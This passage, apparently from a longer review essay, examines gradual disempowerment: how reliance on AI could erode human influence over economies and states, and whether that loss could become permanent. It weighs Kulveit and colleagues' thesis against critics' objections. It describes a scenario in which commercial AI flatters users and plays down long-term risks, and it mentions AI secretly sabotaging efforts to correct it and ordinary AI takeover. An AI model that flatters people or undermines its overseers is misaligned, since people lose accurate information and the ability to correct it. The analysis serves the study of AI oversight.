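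His best example is a bottle factory that automatically makes as many bottles as it can. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had a working off switch all along but didn't know he needed to use it. Officials can also be slow to learn of a mistake, and the same adaptation lag does far more harm when a program makes the decisions. If they take 30 days to notice and correct a bad rule for deciding benefit claims, a clerk who handles 20 claims a day will have applied it 600 times by then, while a program that handles 50,000 a day will have applied it 1.5 million times.

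A loss can happen quickly and still be reversible. The bottle maker can stop the line once he understands his mistake, and so can whoever buys the factory from him.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a fuller account of how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. They call their hypothesis gradual disempowerment: humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. They make six claims:

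1. Large systems such as economies and governments now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
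4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread. A company can spend its profits on lobbying, for example, and use the new laws to make more profit.
6. If people lose influence over all these systems together, they could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

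Much of the long-term argument depends on the idea that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Firms therefore have to pay people to make things and persuade people to buy them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content even when no election is near. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments' reliance on their citizens matters even more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

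Their closest real example is the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such a government can use the money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it has less reason to listen to everyone else. However, Norway was a democracy before it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that citizens did not earn. Norway still needs its people to work, though, so it does not show how a state would behave if it did not need them.

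One institution might be able to correct another. If AI took most jobs, for instance, the state could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a weakness in the remedy, but paying people would still be better than leaving them with nothing, and constitutional protection or a share in the ownership of AI might make the income harder to take away.

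### How dependence could feed on itself

In this account, competition is the main cause of growing dependence on AI. A firm that insists on human approval for each investment or order may lose business to a rival that lets AI decide immediately. The city with automated payroll could have paid to keep its clerks' skills up, because residents cannot easily take their taxes to another city. A haulage company with thin margins may not have that choice.

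Regulation may also favour AI over people. Employers must pay human staff a minimum wage, keep them safe and contribute to their social security, while according to Kulveit and colleagues, AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" with few equivalent costs. The word "vacuum" was already an exaggeration in 2025, given the European Union's rules on banks' technology suppliers, but those rules do little to change the relative cost of software and staff.

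People may also stop learning a skill before any machine can replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose a course costs $60,000 and raises a graduate's pay by $10,000 a year, and so pays for itself in six years. If applicants expect AI to take over the work in five years, they have good reason not to enroll. If the AI then takes fifteen years to arrive, employers will have spent a decade short of trained people and will be eager to buy whatever automation exists. The mistaken forecast will thus have helped cause the dependence. However, a shortage also raises wages, which limits this effect. If the course added $15,000 a year instead, it would pay for itself in four years, and some applicants would return.

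This differs from the deskilling that researchers have looked for in pilots and endoscopists, who already had the skill when automation arrived. It would also be hard to detect, since a fall in enrolment has many possible causes and no one can test the people who never enrolled.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process but emphasizes its pace more. People first use AI to write emails, then to run departments and supply chains. Work then moves so fast that people need more AI just to keep up, which the paper calls self-reinforcing dependence. Eventually essential infrastructure and markets cannot run without AI, people have lost the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Armies face the same pressure, because one without AI would lose to one with it. No one decides to give up control, and each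 step saves time or money.

Kulveit and colleagues mainly examine why institutions might stop serving people, while Hendrycks and colleagues examine why people might be unable to give up automated systems. The second concern is closer to ordinary dependence and doesn't require institutions to turn against anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a scenario, without estimating how quickly any step would happen or how likely it is. They also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons to stay strong. This fits their view that a state that held back would be in danger, but it also shows how hard it is for competing states to act on a warning about competition.

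Their comparison with power grids also supports a less alarming conclusion. A country cannot turn off its grid without immense harm, yet governments still regulate electricity prices, close old power stations and build new ones. People can usually control a system if they can change its parts, and they could keep that ability long after a complete shutdown had become unthinkable.

### What would make the loss permanent

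Dependence on AI can be extremely hard to end and still be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet this test if people can still overrule the system, replace it or change the rules for using it. For example, the Pentagon depended heavily on Claude in February 2026 but ordered its removal that same month.

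The argument needs several more premises to get from harmful dependence to permanent loss of control. One is that the pressure to automate is worldwide. Otherwise some countries could hold back, and the rest could learn from them or ask them for help. But holding back may not be a free choice. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman mention that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, its government took them up again, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed outsiders. A country that kept people in charge of its army might face a similar decision.

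The argument also holds only if no outside group keeps practicing the alternative. Even a small group could revive a skill. If 1,000 people still know how to do a job, and everyone who knows it can train one newcomer a year, about a million people will know it after ten years ($1{,}000 \times 2^{10} = 1{,}024{,}000$). But the automated system has to keep running for those ten years, and whoever controls it has to allow the training. The group also has to know how to do the job at a useful scale, since knowing how to grow vegetables by hand isn't enough to feed a city.

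Finally, the systems would have to maintain themselves. As long as people make the chips, repair the power lines and replace the routers, they have some influence over anyone who wants the systems to run. The breakdowns of 2026 ended when human engineers found the fault. If people forgot how to do this work before machines could do it, the systems would probably collapse, as in Forster's story. That would be a catastrophe for everyone who depended on them, but any survivors would be free of them. Smaller breakdowns might even help people keep their skills, as they did in the simulation by Park and colleagues.

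If each of these three premises had a 50% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three are true would be 12.5%. But they probably aren't independent, because worldwide competition would put pressure on any group that kept the old methods and would also reward whoever built machines that needed no human repairs. The joint chance could therefore be much closer to 50%. The individual chances could also be far lower than 50%, and nobody has good estimates of them or of the joint chance.

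### How an arrangement could last

Human institutions usually change or collapse eventually, so anyone who predicts a permanent outcome has to explain what would be different. Finnveden and colleagues suggest the difference could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They call this "lock-in", using the term more broadly than economists do, to mean that some important feature of the long-term future was uncertain and has become much less so.

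They list four things that have brought down governments in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour different values, and rebellion from within. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Its AI officials would not grow old, and its AI soldiers would not mutiny if they reliably shared its goals. Some of these changes might matter less than they seem. An analysis they cite, by Anders Sandberg, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, so most must lose power for other reasons.

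Copying could protect the institution's goals from accidental change. Suppose that a stored instruction has a 1% chance of being wrong after a year. With three independent copies and a rule that follows the majority, the instruction fails only if at least two are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003.$$

This is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and engineers have more efficient methods. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the copies must be in different places, where one earthquake cannot destroy them all.

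Preserving an instruction is easier than making sure that AI keeps following it. An AI system has to learn about new situations, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting a fresh copy of the original system to judge each difficult decision. They think such methods would probably work, but are less certain about this than about storing information. They also say that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the intended goals in the first place.

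Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what would be feasible and say little about how likely it is. They also make the strong assumption that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Gradual disempowerment involves no such agreement, since it happens while people are attending to other things. They do briefly suggest that values might settle without any special effort, for example if people stopped ageing, all the major technologies already existed and AI could reliably follow any goal, but their long paper is about deliberate design.

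The two arguments are also in tension. If AI can faithfully preserve a goal for a million years, people could use it to preserve their own right to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that an institution could resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as democratic voting. If AI cannot preserve goals faithfully, the arrangement will keep drifting, and it is much harder to say that any particular outcome is permanent. But continued drift would not necessarily return control to people.

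Even some supporters of the idea have found it hard to establish. In the blog post *Weak point in “most important century”*, a proponent identifies the possibility of societies staying stable for billions of years as a weak point in his own argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later wrote the longer analysis with Finnveden and Shulman. That analysis answers much of the question of feasibility, but not whether anyone would want to build such a stable institution or could persuade rivals to agree to it.

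### Whether people could respond in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that most work on the problem can wait because people should be able to see gradual disempowerment coming. In a sudden seizure of power, it may be too late to respond by the time the danger is obvious. A gradual process would give people years to study it, a growing reason to stop it, and powerful AI to help them.

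This objection is reasonable for problems that become visible while people can still act, and the slow reorganisation of factories around electricity shows that the time available can be long. But it assumes that warning signs appear before the alternatives disappear, and Collingridge's dilemma is that they often don't. People can also have a strong reason to act and be unable to, as in Forster's story, where everyone had the strongest possible reason to repair the Machine when it stopped but no one could.

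Using AI to fix the problem has a similar weakness, since people would be asking for help from the systems they were worried about. The critic allows for this by assuming that the AI isn't secretly sabotaging them. The critic also argues that AI only slightly out of line with human wishes would soon be corrected, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on the flaw throughout the years in which people were losing influence. If the AI were good enough, it would help to correct itself, and if it were bad enough to prevent this, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. This leaves only a narrow range for gradual disempowerment as a separate risk. The argument is plausible if the flaw is technical, but less persuasive if customers like the flaw and companies profit from it.

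The critic considers that possibility too, and finds the case for gradual disempowerment stronger than expected. The scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. Many people choose AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks. Truthful AI is still on sale and provides information that could prompt a response, but too few people want it. Those who do want it give warnings that sound like personal attacks, so most people ignore them. The people who use AI most freely gain money and influence, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing.

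Wiener's bottle maker would have stopped if he had known about the unsold stock. The customers in this scenario could find out but prefer not to. This problem is harder because better monitoring would not solve it. Still, the scenario depends on this preference being very common and lasting a very long time. The critic also points out that people who visibly suffered from their AI would be a warning to others, and their children might choose differently.

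### Owners, well-designed AI and relative power

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people would lose economic power as AI took over paid work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that the income has to go to someone. If AI systems earn no wages and own no property, all of it goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The result would be an extreme concentration of power among a few people, a risk the critic takes seriously. But the critic argues that a few dozen political and business leaders, each with a truthful AI adviser, would have good reasons to cooperate before competition destroyed them all. The critic guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power, even though AI reliably does what its users want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't reliably do what its users want.

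This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would be disempowered, but a weaker one to the worry that a population could end up exposed to systems it cannot replace, since most people could be in that position while a few owners were firmly in charge. Having someone in charge does matter, because the public can at least direct its demands at a person. But owners who need neither workers nor soldiers have less reason to listen.

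People may also lose relative power and still live better. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, has argued that such a loss need not be bad in itself. In a hypothetical economy, 100 people produce 100 units a year. Wages make up 60 units, shared equally, and the other 40 go to the ten people who own all the capital. The 90 people without capital get 54 units. If AI then does all the work, output rises to 1,000, and the state taxes 20% of it and shares the money equally among everyone, the 90 get 180 units. Their share of output falls from 54% to 18%, but each of them receives more than three times as much.

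Most people would probably accept that bargain if they could be sure of keeping it. The 90 used to earn their 54 units by doing work that the economy needed and that they could refuse to do. Now they get 180 because the state chooses to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, as in this example, where people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. They count the relative kind as a great loss too, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. People who care mainly about living well may disagree, but they still have reason to care whether the relative kind makes the absolute kind more likely. The example suggests that it could, since the 90 would have little to bargain with if the tax were cut.

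A more basic challenge is that handing decisions to AI might be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A well-aligned AI, one that reliably acted as people would want, could make better decisions for them, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. The piece compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

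Comparing people who depend on AI to children who depend on their parents is fair if the AI is well aligned. But children eventually take over their own affairs, and until then their parents answer to courts and relatives. A reversible handover gets most of the benefit of good AI and limits the damage if people have misjudged it. To keep that option, someone has to maintain the skills and authority to step in, and will occasionally overrule a correct decision. The case for keeping this option is strongest at the start, when people have the least evidence of how the AI behaves. The critic also wants strong evidence of alignment before any handover, so the two sides differ mainly on what to do once the evidence is good. Kulveit and colleagues would still worry, because each AI system could do what its user asked while competition among users produced a society none of them wanted.

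### Resistance and its timing

People usually resist losing their livelihoods. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios describe society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He notes that in these scenarios each loss of influence leads to another, and nothing counteracts the process. He also thinks they leave out too much about how change would happen, including how people interpret a new technology, organise for or against it, and fight over it.

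Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting automation. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. The European Union also has stricter rules on AI than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control of its own industry, so Jedlička expects several paths instead of one worldwide decline.

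He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect AI to transform the world, whether or not it has done so yet. A warning can therefore prevent what it predicts if enough people believe it and act. This is a useful correction to forecasts that assume the public will not react. It also applies to the premise that the pressure to automate is worldwide, because a single large country that turned against AI could keep alternatives to it available for everyone.

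Resistance may still come too late. Suppose that a society has no fallback for 10% of its essential tasks and that this share grows by 15% a year. Unchecked, the share would reach 100% in about 16 and a half years. Now suppose that opposition grows along with dependence and stops the increase at 60%. The opposition has succeeded if the society can still restore human control at that level, but if the last chance to do so was at 50%, it has only prevented things from getting worse. It is therefore not enough to show that people will push back. They would have to do so before the point of no return, and neither side has located that point.

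Workers' power also depends on when they use it. The screenwriters could stop production because studios needed scripts from them. A strike by people whose work AI can already do would do their employer little harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to weaken for this reason and because governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička responds that Kulveit and colleagues dismiss revolt too quickly, but he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it, which would strengthen dependence.

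Societies have often escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who came through it. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His paper shows that a smooth decline is only one of many possible futures, but it does not estimate how likely any of them is or give a method for determining which mechanisms would prevail.

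### Institutions that were already weak

Kulveit and colleagues begin from the claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Some critics doubt this, and suggest that weak institutions may cause dependence on AI more than they result from it. American states were running unemployment insurance on decades-old software long before chatbots could have been a factor, and the FAA's difficulties with new equipment go back to the 1980s.

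Some evidence suggests a wider problem. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what different groups had wanted. When most citizens disagreed with the wealthy or with organised interests, they generally lost. However, the wealthy and the average citizen often wanted the same thing, which makes their separate influence hard to measure. In international tests, the share of American adults with very low literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and it included the pandemic.

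Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that people have some influence to lose. It does not claim that institutions are just or that they satisfy everyone. But if the critics are right about the current state of institutions, the danger could arrive sooner and with less capable AI, because weak institutions would take longer to respond to dependence. In that case, the need for human labour must also be a less reliable protection than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, because American governments needed workers and taxpayers throughout the years that Gilens and Page studied.

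It also becomes harder to tell what effect AI has had. If citizens have little influence over policy in 2035, AI may have reduced it, or they may already have had little in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shares of national output that go to AI and to labour, and the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. Those figures would show how much people had handed over to AI. Finding out whether people could take it back would also require records of how often public opinion changes policy and how many essential services can still run without AI. Record-keeping would have to start while the results are still likely to vary from place to place.
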